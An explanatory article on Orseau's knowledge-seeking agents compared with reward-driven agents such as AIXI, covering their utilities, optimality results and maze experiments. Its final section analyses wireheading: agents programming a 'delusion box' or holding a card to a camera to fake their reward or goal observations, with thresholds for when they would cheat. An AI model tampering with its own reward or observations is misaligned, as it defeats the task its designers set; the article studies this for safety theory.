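# Knowledge-seeking agents as an alternative to reward-driven agents, and the difficulty of directing them

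## Agents that need a teacher and agents that do not

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about the world it acts in. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech in Paris, proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the reinforcement learning agent, which acts to collect a reward that someone else defines. The full agent is a mathematical definition that no computer could run. Researchers have tested small approximations in toy worlds, but they mainly use the idea in theory, to work out what an agent would do if nobody gave it a task and it acted only to learn.

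### The parts of an agent

Orseau's agent shares nearly all of its machinery with reward-driven agents. In both cases an agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action $a$, the environment returns an observation $o$, and the agent picks its next action in the light of everything up to that point. After $t$ turns the record of the exchange is a history:

$$h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$$

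The agent cannot inspect the world directly, so it must rely on the history alone. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested agents of this family in a grid of tiles where each observation is four bits, one per direction, set to 1 if there is a wall on that side and 0 if not. Many tiles look identical, so the agent has to infer where it is from the moves it has made.

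A utility function $u(h_t)$ assigns each history a number, and the agent acts to make those numbers high. For example, Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a goal-seeking agent whose utility is 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 at all other times.

An agent that counted only the next turn would be hopeless at anything that needs preparation. So it adds up utility over future turns, each with a weight $\gamma_k$, and chooses the course of action with the highest expected total:

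$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k\, u(h_k)\right]$$

The weights set the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts utility when it plans. Ring and Orseau's reward-driven agent gives full weight to every turn up to $m$ steps ahead and none to later turns. Their knowledge-seeking agent gives weight only to the turn exactly $m$ steps ahead. That makes sense for an agent that learns, because what it knows at that turn includes whatever it learned on the way. Another common choice is a weight that shrinks by a fixed factor every turn. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 turns carry 99 percent of the total weight, so planning further ahead adds very little.

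An expected value needs probabilities, and the agent does not know which environment it is in. It works with a list of hypotheses, each a complete rule for how some possible environment would answer every action. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight $w_\nu$, which is the agent's degree of belief in it. The agent's overall prediction is an average over all the hypotheses by weight, and theorists call that average the mixture, $\xi$. After every observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well:

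$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(o), \qquad w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

A simple example is an agent with one button, one lamp and two hypotheses. Under the first hypothesis the button always lights the lamp, and under the second it lights the lamp half the time. If the agent starts with a weight of one half on each, the mixture puts the chance of light at three quarters. The agent presses the button and the lamp lights. The weight on "always" rises to two thirds, the weight on "half the time" falls to one third, and the mixture now puts the chance of light at five sixths. If the lamp had stayed dark, the weight on "always" would have dropped to zero permanently.

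To plan, the agent considers every possible sequence of actions and observations up to its horizon, scores each one with the utility function, and takes the first step of the best plan. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The grid world has five actions (four moves and standing still) and sixteen possible observations, which gives eighty branches per turn and about ten billion billion sequences over ten turns. The theory deliberately assumes unlimited computation because its purpose is to define ideal behaviour without that constraint.

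### Reward and its problems

In reinforcement learning, the utility comes from outside the agent. The environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward, $u(h_t) = r_t$. In the grid world of Aslanides and colleagues, the agent gets −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. On a tile with a hidden dispenser, it gets 100 with some fixed probability. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest probability and stay there forever. The experimenters chose these rewards, and if they had rewarded touching walls instead, the same agent would have kept touching walls.

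Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent of this kind. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's overview of the model, defines the agent's task as maximising the sum of its future rewards. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Each starts with the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This weighting is a quantitative form of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Hutter added actions and rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is expected reward over all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

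Any reward-driven agent must choose between exploiting what it already knows and exploring for something better. Suppose the grid agent has found a dispenser that gives a reward one time in four. A better one may exist, but dispensers look exactly like empty tiles, so the agent can only find it by leaving and giving up reward on every turn it spends searching. AIXI has no separate rule for this choice. The sum it maximises already includes the expected gain from exploring, so it explores whenever doing so makes that sum larger. *From AGI to ASI* therefore describes the trade-off as solved implicitly.

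Orseau found a flaw in that solution in 2010. In some environments, AIXI does not explore enough to reach the best possible behaviour, even given unlimited time. If the mixture puts enough weight on a hypothesis under which some action brings lasting loss, AIXI avoids the action and so never collects the observation that would refute the hypothesis. Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of these agents, that AIXI learns to predict accurately how much reward its own way of acting will bring, but may not learn what other ways of acting would have brought.

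Wireheading is a separate problem in which an agent raises its measured success by tampering with the measurement instead of doing the task. The name recalls laboratory rats that kept stimulating their own reward circuitry once they could do so directly.

### Orseau's complaint

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, observes that rewards are "necessarily given by some 'teacher'", who thereby defines the tasks to solve. AIXI as it stands is therefore not a fully autonomous agent, and this objection would hold even if AIXI explored perfectly and never touched its own reward signal. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), the journal version, adds that AIXI may be "an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent".

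The word "necessarily" is arguably a little strong. In the mathematics, the reward is only one part of the input, and a thermometer could produce it instead of a person. But someone would still have to connect the thermometer to the reward input and decide that warm is good. AIXI cannot make that decision itself, and without it AIXI has nothing to pursue, because all actions are equally good if the reward never changes.

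In this literature, "autonomous" means only that the agent needs no one to define its task. Removing the reward signal does not by itself make an agent autonomous. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no outside reward, but somebody still set its task by writing the goal into its utility function. A knowledge-seeking agent also has a designer, who writes its code, chooses its sensors and starting weights, and specifies once that learning is what counts. But the designer does not have to judge which outcomes in a particular world are good.

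Calling an agent autonomous in Orseau's sense does not imply that it is conscious or has free will. Nor does it specify how much supervision the agent gets in deployment. An agent would be just as autonomous in this sense if people ran it in a sealed laboratory, watched every step and switched it off at a set time.

Orseau describes the knowledge-seeking agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, but it cannot act to change what it sees. AIXI uses the same predictor to choose actions that bring reward. Orseau's agent also uses the predictor to choose actions, but it acts to learn, and its utility rises as its observations narrow down which environment it is in. Aslanides and colleagues point out that, in implementation, such agents differ from their reward-driven counterpart only in the utility function.

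Changing that one part removes the dilemma between exploring and exploiting. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2013, Orseau says that "exploration is exploitation". The agent does not seek reward, so it gives up nothing it values when it explores. In the grid world, an agent that treated rewards as ordinary observations would have reason to stay on a dispenser only until it had learned how often the dispenser gives a reward. Then it would leave a steady supply of hundreds to look at a tile it had not tried.

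### Where the idea came from

The idea of a curious machine is about twenty years older than Orseau's paper. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, dates his basic idea to 1990 and 1991. He observes that babies and scientists explore without any external reward, and that they lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable however hard they try. In his early designs, one learning system predicted the results of actions, and a second chose the actions and received an internal reward based on the first system's errors or progress. Researchers were still discussing the idea when Orseau presented his agent at the 2011 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory. Auer, Lim and Watkins (2011), in *Models for Autonomously Motivated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*,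 an invited lecture at the same meeting, took up Schmidhuber's intuition and contrasted the algorithms of the time with animals and infants, which appear to explore with a purpose of their own.

Schmidhuber was designing systems that could train, while Orseau wanted a definition of ideal behaviour that one could prove theorems about, as Hutter had done for reward-driven agents. Orseau and Mark Ring introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in a 2011 paper, where they compared it with reward-driven, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents in worlds where an agent can rewrite its own observations. They concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as its designers would expect. To be open about their standard of rigour, they labelled most of their reasoning "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs.

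Orseau's own paper of the same year proved that, for a class of horizons, the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible behaviour for its goal of exploring the world. AIXI lacks this kind of guarantee for reward, but the two results concern different goals, so they don't show that either agent is better at any shared task.

The proof held only for deterministic worlds, where the same history and action always produce the same observation. In a world with real randomness, the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information, and Orseau concedes in the MIRI interview that it might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* with a version for worlds that involve chance. They proved that it does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of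 actions it does not take, which AIXI need not learn. Orseau published the journal version of the 2011 paper in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2014.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions that includes those of Orseau's agents. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, gave the first proof of near-optimal long-run behaviour for an agent that predicts its own future reward without modelling the environment. The findings on curiosity are less settled. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, showed that agents which maximise standard curiosity rewards, including some forms of information gain, can end up with poorer evidence about their world than if they had acted differently.

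None of this work shows whether an agent that chooses its own goals would be more useful than one that follows a teacher's rewards, or whether anyone could get it to do a given job. With a reward-driven agent, people can at least use the rewards to specify the job.

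## How the agent measures what it learns

An agent that acts only to learn needs a number for how much it has learned, because its planning formula adds up numbers. Orseau defined two such numbers in 2011, both of which measure how improbable an observation was. In 2013 Orseau and colleagues defined a third, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. The three produce much the same behaviour in worlds without chance, but can produce very different behaviour when chance is involved.

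### Three utilities

The mixture $\xi$ gives every possible next observation a probability. The Square utility is minus the probability of what the agent then saw:

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(o_t)$$

Here $\xi(o_t)$ stands for the probability of $o_t$ given the history so far and the action just taken. The utility is −1 for an observation that the agent was certain of and close to 0 for one that it thought nearly impossible. The agent maximizes utility, so it seeks out situations where it is least confident in its predictions. It expects $o$ with probability $\xi(o)$ and scores $-\xi(o)$ if $o$ occurs, so its expected utility is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is where the name comes from.

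The Shannon utility uses the logarithm instead:

$$u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(o_t)$$

This is surprise, measured in bits. An observation with probability one half carries 1 bit, one with probability one quarter carries 2 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand observation carries about 10. The expected surprise is the entropy of the prediction, which is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = -\sum_o \xi(o) \log_2 \xi(o)$$

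Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprise of a long run of observations is the sum of the surprises of the individual observations. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which restates these definitions, Leike (2016) therefore defines the value of a plan as the expected surprise of everything the agent will see up to its horizon.

Square utility can never exceed 0, while Shannon utility has no upper limit, and the two differ most on very rare observations. If the probability of an observation falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, its Square utility rises by less than 0.01, but its Shannon utility rises by about 13 bits.

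The Kullback-Leibler utility is based on the agent's beliefs instead of its predictions. The agent has a weight $w_\nu$ on each hypothesis $\nu$, and those weights have an entropy of their own. It is 0 if one hypothesis has all the weight, 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 3 bits for eight. The utility of an observation is the entropy of the weights before it minus the entropy after it:

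$$u_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{Ent}(w \text{ before } o_t) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \text{ after } o_t)$$

This is information gain, and the agent with one button and one lamp shows how it differs from surprise. That agent was split evenly between "the button always lights the lamp" and "it lights the lamp half the time", so its beliefs had an entropy of 1 bit and it gave light a probability of three quarters. If the lamp stays dark, the surprise is 2 bits, but the information gain is 1 bit, because "always" is ruled out and the entropy falls to 0. If the lamp lights, the surprise is 0.42 bits. The weight on "always" then rises only to two thirds, which leaves an entropy of 0.92 bits and a gain of just 0.08. Before pressing the button, the agent can therefore expect to gain $0.75 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.31$ bits.

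The name "Kullback-Leibler" comes from a second way of writing the expected gain. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$. Aslanides substitutes this into the two entropies, averages over the possible observations, and arrives at

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{KL}}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o) \log_2 \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another, and here it compares a single hypothesis with the mixture. If all the hypotheses predict the same result for an action, every divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing from that action. The most valuable actions are those on which its hypotheses disagree most.

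Each of these utilities goes into the planning formula where the reward used to be:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k\, u(h_k)\right], \qquad u = r_k,\; u_{\text{Square}},\; u_{\text{Shannon}} \text{ or } u_{\text{KL}}$$

Setting the utility $u$ to the reward $r_k$ gives the reward-driven agent and leaves the rest of the planning procedure unchanged. With the Kullback-Leibler utility, the agent must also work out how each imagined observation would change its beliefs.

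If every turn up to the horizon counts equally, the total gain along a plan is the entropy now minus the entropy at the horizon, because the entropy after each turn cancels the entropy before the next. So the agent effectively chooses the plan after which it expects to be least uncertain. The total gain over its whole life can never exceed the entropy it started with, whereas total surprise has no such limit.

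### Three sources of one bit

Suppose an agent can look at three things. There is a coin that it knows to be fair. There is a sealed box with two equally likely contents. And there is a sensor that reports which of two equally likely hypotheses is true and is right 90 percent of the time. In each case the agent faces two possible observations with probability one half each, so the expected surprise is 1 bit:

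$$-0.5 \log_2 0.5 - 0.5 \log_2 0.5 = 1$$

A Shannon agent is indifferent between the three, and so is a Square agent, which expects −0.5 from each.

The expected information gains are different. Tossing the coin leaves the agent's beliefs as they were, so the gain is 0. Opening the box takes it from two equally likely possibilities to one certainty, and the gain is 1 bit. A sensor reading moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy that remains is

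$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and the gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

Now the agent looks at each of them again. The coin is exactly as surprising as before and as uninformative. The box holds what the agent already saw, so both surprise and gain are 0. For the sensor, suppose the first reading favoured hypothesis A, which now has weight 0.9. The second reading will agree with the first if A is true and the sensor is right, or if A is false and the sensor is wrong:

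$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If the readings agree, the weight on A rises to $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$, the entropy falls from 0.47 to about 0.10 bits, and the gain is 0.37. If they disagree, they cancel out and the agent is back at even odds. Its entropy rises to 1 bit, which is a gain of −0.53. The expected gain is

$$0.82 \times 0.37 - 0.18 \times 0.53 \approx 0.21$$

A single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but the expected gain is never negative.

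| Source | Expected surprise, first look | Expected gain, first look | Expected surprise, second look | Expected gain, second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% sensor | 1 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

From the second look onward, the Shannon agent always prefers the coin. The Kullback-Leibler agent opens the box first and then uses the sensor until further readings hardly change its beliefs.

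Expected surprise equals expected information gain plus expected noise, where noise is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The coin's 1 bit is all noise, the box's 1 bit is all information, and the sensor's 1 bit is 0.53 bits of information and 0.47 bits of noise. A Shannon agent maximises the total, so it pursues knowledge only when no noise is available instead.

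### The detuned television

If a detuned television has a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random, every frame of static carries 10,000 bits of surprise. An experiment with a thousand equally likely results offers about 10, so a Shannon agent has no reason to stop watching the static. A Square agent has no reason to stop either, because each frame is worth almost exactly 0 to it, the most that any observation can be worth.

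Orseau's 2011 agent could get stuck watching the static even without valuing noise for its own sake, because it considers only deterministic worlds. It has no hypothesis under which the static is random. Each hypothesis predicts the picture exactly, and each new pixel rules out hypotheses that held roughly half of the agent's remaining belief. This appears to the agent as steady progress towards a very long rule that generates the picture, but no such rule exists, so the progress never ends. Changing only the utility would not help because, as Leike notes, expected surprise and expected information gain are identical if all the hypotheses are deterministic.

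Even with hypotheses that involve chance, a Shannon agent would keep watching the static. It would soon conclude that the static is random, but its utility rewards improbable observations whether or not they teach it anything. Curiosity-driven neural networks can fail in a similar way.

The 2013 agent, known as KL-KSA, changes both the hypotheses, which can now involve chance, and the utility, which is now information gain. It would probably watch the television for a while, because at first "this is random" competes with hypotheses about hidden patterns. As those hypotheses make wrong predictions, the agent gives them less weight, and the information it expects to gain from another frame approaches zero. Anything else that might still teach it something is then worth more to it than watching.

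Leike also gives an example in which a surprise-seeking agent fails without any static. The universal mixture includes programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. The example has two possible worlds and two actions. Action A has a 10 percent chance of returning an observation that identifies the world, and action B has a 50 percent chance of returning one that is the same in both worlds. With either action, the world ends if no observation is returned. Under A, the mixture gives each of the two possible observations a probability of 0.05, and the entropy formula yields 0.43 bits. Under B, it yields 0.5 bits, so the agent takes B, which teaches it nothing. Leike avoids the problem by assuming a mixture whose probabilities add up to 1.

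### What theorists have proved

The main theorem of 2011 concerns what happens in the limit of unlimited time. Take an agent with policy $\pi$ (its complete rule for acting) in the true world $\mu$, and compare the utility it can expect from now on with what the best possible policy could expect from the same point. Orseau proved that for a class of horizons the gap closes:

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$$

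In Aslanides's formulation, the Square and Shannon agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal, each judged by its own utility, provided that the true world is deterministic and is one of the agent's hypotheses.

A short calculation shows why such a result is plausible. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes the true world, so it must give the actual history at least the probability $w_\mu \mu(h)$, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true world. In a deterministic world $\mu(h) = 1$, so the agent's total lifetime surprise is at most $\log_2 (1/w_\mu)$. If the true world started with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent can collect at most 1,000 bits of surprise. It seeks them out until hardly any remain within its horizon. In a noisy world, each coin toss halves $\mu(h)$ and so adds another bit of available surprise, and the argument fails.

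The theorem does not guarantee how quickly the agent learns, so an agent that stood still for a million turns and then explored perfectly would satisfy it. The theorem also compares policies only from the point the agent has reached, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better there.

In 2013, Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and their theorem covers worlds that involve chance. In Leike's formulation, the mixture's estimate of a policy's value converges to the true value for every policy, including those the agent never follows. The agent could then accurately predict how much reward a quite different policy would earn, although it never tried to earn any.

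This holds, roughly, because the total information to be gained is finite and the agent always follows the plan with the highest expected gain. If some plan's expected gain stayed substantial, the agent would eventually gain more than the total. So at some point, no plan has more than a negligible expected gain. By the divergence formula, a plan's expected gain is zero only if the hypotheses that still have weight agree on its results. The true world is among those hypotheses, so the agent's predictions for every plan are close to correct.

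The argument requires that the agent can list its hypotheses, that the true world is on the list, and that the total is finite. According to Leike, the total may not converge over an infinite horizon unless the agent discounts later turns or its starting weights have finite entropy.

Predicting accurately also doesn't make the agent certain which world is the true one. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and afterwards the agent can hold the same hypothesis about a later date. There are always such hypotheses among all computable worlds, so the agent's uncertainty never disappears completely.

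### Why AIXI lacks this guarantee

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Leike shows that this isn't enough by retelling a proof by Orseau, which amounts to a world with a lever and a corridor. Pulling the lever brings a reward of one half every turn, while walking down the corridor brings no reward. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it, so one trip uses up nearly all the future turns that the agent takes into account.

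After some point, AIXI never enters the corridor again. Suppose instead that it kept going back forever. Each time it entered, the reward still ahead of it would be close to zero. AIXI predicts its own future reward correctly in the long run, so its estimate would eventually be close to zero too. But the estimate for its best plan can't fall below $w_\mu/2$, because AIXI always gives some weight $w_\mu$ to the true world, where staying at the lever is worth one half.

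A second world is identical up to that point, but from then on the corridor leads to a reward of 1 on every turn. AIXI has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it stays at the lever and misses half of the available reward for ever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The theorem applies to any starting weights over a class that includes all computable worlds.

A Kullback-Leibler agent also chooses whatever looks best under its mixture, but nothing in its world can work like the lever, because every source of information eventually runs out and the agent then gains nothing by staying with it. For a Shannon agent in a world with chance, a fair coin works exactly like the lever. It provides one bit per turn forever, so the agent can stay with it and never examine the rest of the world.

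### The agents in a maze

No computer can run the ideal agent. Leike derives bounds on how far knowledge-seeking agents are from being computable. If the horizon is finite, some procedure eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Experiments therefore need much smaller agents.

Aslanides and colleagues tested all three utilities in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles with one dispenser, which gave a reward on 75 percent of turns. They replaced the list of all computable worlds with one of two models that had extensive knowledge about mazes built in. In the location model, the agent knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. In the tile model, which they call the Dirichlet model, the agent knew neither the layout nor how often the dispenser gave a reward, and it held separate beliefs about every tile. Listing all possible mazes was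 infeasible because even a 6 by 6 grid with only walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion layouts.

The agents also used shortcuts in planning. They looked only 6 turns ahead, although with their discount factor of 0.99 those turns account for just 6 percent of the total weight. Even 6 turns allow about 260 billion sequences of actions and observations, so the agents used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. They took 600 samples per move.

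Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 turns and recorded the percentage of reachable tiles it visited. The table shows the averages, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Agent | Tile model | Location model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8 (0.9) | 77.2 (20.6) |
| Square | 86.9 (7.8) | 66.2 (27.4) |
| Shannon | 72.7 (10.0) | 65.9 (29.6) |

The Kullback-Leibler agent did best with both models. With the tile model, it led Square by about 12 points, far more than chance would explain over 50 runs. With the location model, it led by 11 points, but the runs varied so much that this lead only slightly exceeds the margin of error of about 9.5 points at 95 percent confidence.

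Changing the Kullback-Leibler agent's model made a bigger difference than changing the utility from Square to Kullback-Leibler. In the location model, the position of the dispenser is the only thing to learn. Once the agent has found it, its beliefs have no entropy left, every action is worth zero, and it moves at random. The experiment counted tiles visited, while the agent was maximising information, so a score of 77 percent doesn't mean that it failed to learn. In the tile model, the agent can learn something from every unvisited tile. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the agent found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By turn 440 it had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze and was still refining its estimates for tiles it had already visited.

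In the location model, the Square and Shannon agents stay at the dispenser once they find it. It gives a reward on three turns out of four, which produces 0.81 bits of surprise per turn, and by then nothing else in the maze is unpredictable. Even the ordinary maze therefore contains a source of noise like the television, though a weaker one.

The Shannon agent's low score with the tile model probably comes more from the planner than from the idea of seeking surprise. The tree search requires an upper limit on utility, but surprise has none. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in $10^{301}$. Relative to that limit, ordinary surprises of a few bits are almost equal, so the search can't easily distinguish good plans from bad ones. He suspects this explains at least part of the low score.

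In this maze, the only lasting source of noise is also the only source of reward. With the location model, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward on average than the reward-driven agent, which had the same beliefs, horizon and number of samples. In theory, no agent with those beliefs should expect more reward than one that maximises it directly. Aslanides repeated the test with over three times as many samples for the reward-driven agent and got a similar result. He considered a quirk of the planner and a bug in the code as explanations, found both implausible, and left the question open. Until somebody explains the result, small differences between agents in this software deserve little weight.

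To test the noise problem directly, Aslanides placed a tile that produced random observations next to the starting position. He drew the observations from a set large enough that each one was less probable than anything the agent could expect to see by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the tile and explored the maze normally. He reports this as a graph without percentages, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the scores in the ordinary maze. The test confirms that the approximate agents behave as the theory predicts, but because he designed the tile to trap agents that seek surprise, it can't show how often a natural environment would contain noise varied enough to trap them.

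## Why the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself

The noisy tile in the maze was part of the world, and an agent could only come across it. Real agents could also produce their own observations, because their sensors are physical objects within their reach. For example, a robot that gets its reward from a camera image could hold a picture in front of the camera. In their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau concluded that three of their four kinds of agent would regularly do this kind of thing, and that the knowledge-seeking agent would not.

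### The delusion box

Their thought experiment adds an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. On each turn the world outside the box produces an observation $o^e_t$. The box runs a program $d_t$ on it, and the agent sees only the output. The agent writes the program itself, so each of its actions has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

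Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary act in the world, such as a step to the left. The box starts with a program that passes every observation on unchanged. The agent could replace that program with one that always shows a sunny meadow, or one that changes only a single number. The outside world has no access to the program, so it cannot react to the deception.

The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to discover this and to be as confident that the box exists as their arguments require. The box stands for any shortcut to high utility that the agent's designers did not intend, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

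### The reward-driven agent's threshold

A reward-driven agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that reward with 1. Whether it does so depends on its credence $P$ that the box exists and on $r$, the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

Ring and Orseau compare the worst case for using the box with the best case for not using it. An agent that uses the box gets 1 per turn if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. An agent that leaves the box alone gets $r$ if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't:

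$$V_{\text{box}} \ge P, \qquad V_{\text{honest}} \le P r + (1 - P)$$

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower limit on the left exceeds the upper limit on the right:

$$P > P r + 1 - P \iff P(2 - r) > 1 \iff P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If honest behaviour brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With an average reward of 0.9, it rises to about 0.91, so an agent that does well honestly needs to be more certain before it switches. But the threshold is below 1 for any honest reward below 1, and the agent can raise its credence as close to 1 as it likes by testing the box. Increasing the reward for honest behaviour therefore only delays the switch.

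The agent starts to cheat at the threshold at the latest. It would probably start much earlier. The program and the ordinary act are separate parts of an action, so the agent may lose nothing by sending a program even if there is no box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the cause of the problem as $r = d(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any tampering and $r$ is the reward the agent observes. An agent that maximises $r$ has no reason to care about $\check r$ once it controls $d$.

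In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, describes a similar problem without a delusion box. He imagines a magic display that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and sends the number to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience doesn't settle whether its reward is the number on the display or whatever number reaches the camera. If the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it would find out which explanation is right. It would then have little reason to put the card down, because the camera would be sending it the maximum reward.

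The interviewers also raise the objection that training uses reward to adjust a system, and the resulting system may pursue something other than reward. Ring and Orseau's argument applies to agents defined as maximising observed reward, so it does not show what a trained system will pursue.

### Goal-seekers and predictors

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent recognises its goal only by what it observes, and each turn of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose that the shortest series of observations that counts as success takes $n$ turns to display, while reaching the goal honestly takes $l$ turns. The box is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and the honest route at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent will use the box once

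$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If the display takes 3 turns and the honest route takes 10, the threshold is 1/128. The agent would turn to the box even if it thought the box had less than a 1 percent chance of existing. The longer the honest route, the lower the threshold, so this agent is most likely to fake the goals that take the most work.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. To predict the outside world, it has to learn that world in detail, and it makes more mistakes doing so than it would learning only that there is a box. Once it assigns more than half of its probability to worlds with a box, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts every observation correctly from then on.

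The reward-driven agent only has to replace its reward to cheat, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor must overwrite their observations, which means they can no longer see the world.

### Why the box has little to teach

In this paper the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that its starting beliefs gave to the whole history $h$. The utility is highest when the history rules out as many possible worlds as it can. The box can rule out very few, because the agent's own program determines what the box displays, and the agent would see the same thing in every world that has a box.

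Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to worlds with a box and $2^{-1000}$ to the true world. If it looks only at displays that it has programmed, the probability of its history can never fall below 1/4, so it can collect at most 2 bits of surprise, however long it watches. If it looks at the outside world, the limit is 1,000 bits, as in the earlier calculation. While it watches the display, it also sees nothing of the outside world, where it could collect the other 998 bits.

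The same reasoning applies to information gain, because all the remaining hypotheses agree about what a known program in a known box will display. The agent may still have a reason to use the box once. If it is 90 percent sure that the box exists, it has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which it can remove by programming the box to display a pattern that the world would never produce. A second test would teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, which is compatible with using it once.

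In the MIRI interview, Orseau warns against confusing knowledge-seeking with learning to predict all possible futures. An agent designed to predict perfectly could succeed by jumping into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did, but it would learn nothing about the world it left behind. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a jump, and Orseau and colleagues showed that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

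### Can anything else resist faking?

Orseau explains in the interview that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent already knows whatever it would put there, so it can't learn anything by finding it. He adds that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he says he isn't completely sure. "Non-trivial" excludes a utility function that gives every history the same number, which can't be faked either but gives the agent no reason to do anything.

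The claim that only knowledge has this property is probably too strong. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied to Ring and Orseau with a counterexample in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). It describes an agent in a world with three switches. The agent can see two of them, and it scores 1 on each turn that its action matches the third. It can also replace both readings with values it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box.

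The switches follow a regular pattern, except for a 1 percent chance of an irregular change on each turn. If the agent faked its readings, it would stop noticing these changes and gradually lose track of the third switch. After 69 turns, the chance that no irregular change had occurred would be only about 50 percent. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves its readings alone, because its score depends on its best estimate of the switch and false readings would make that estimate worse.

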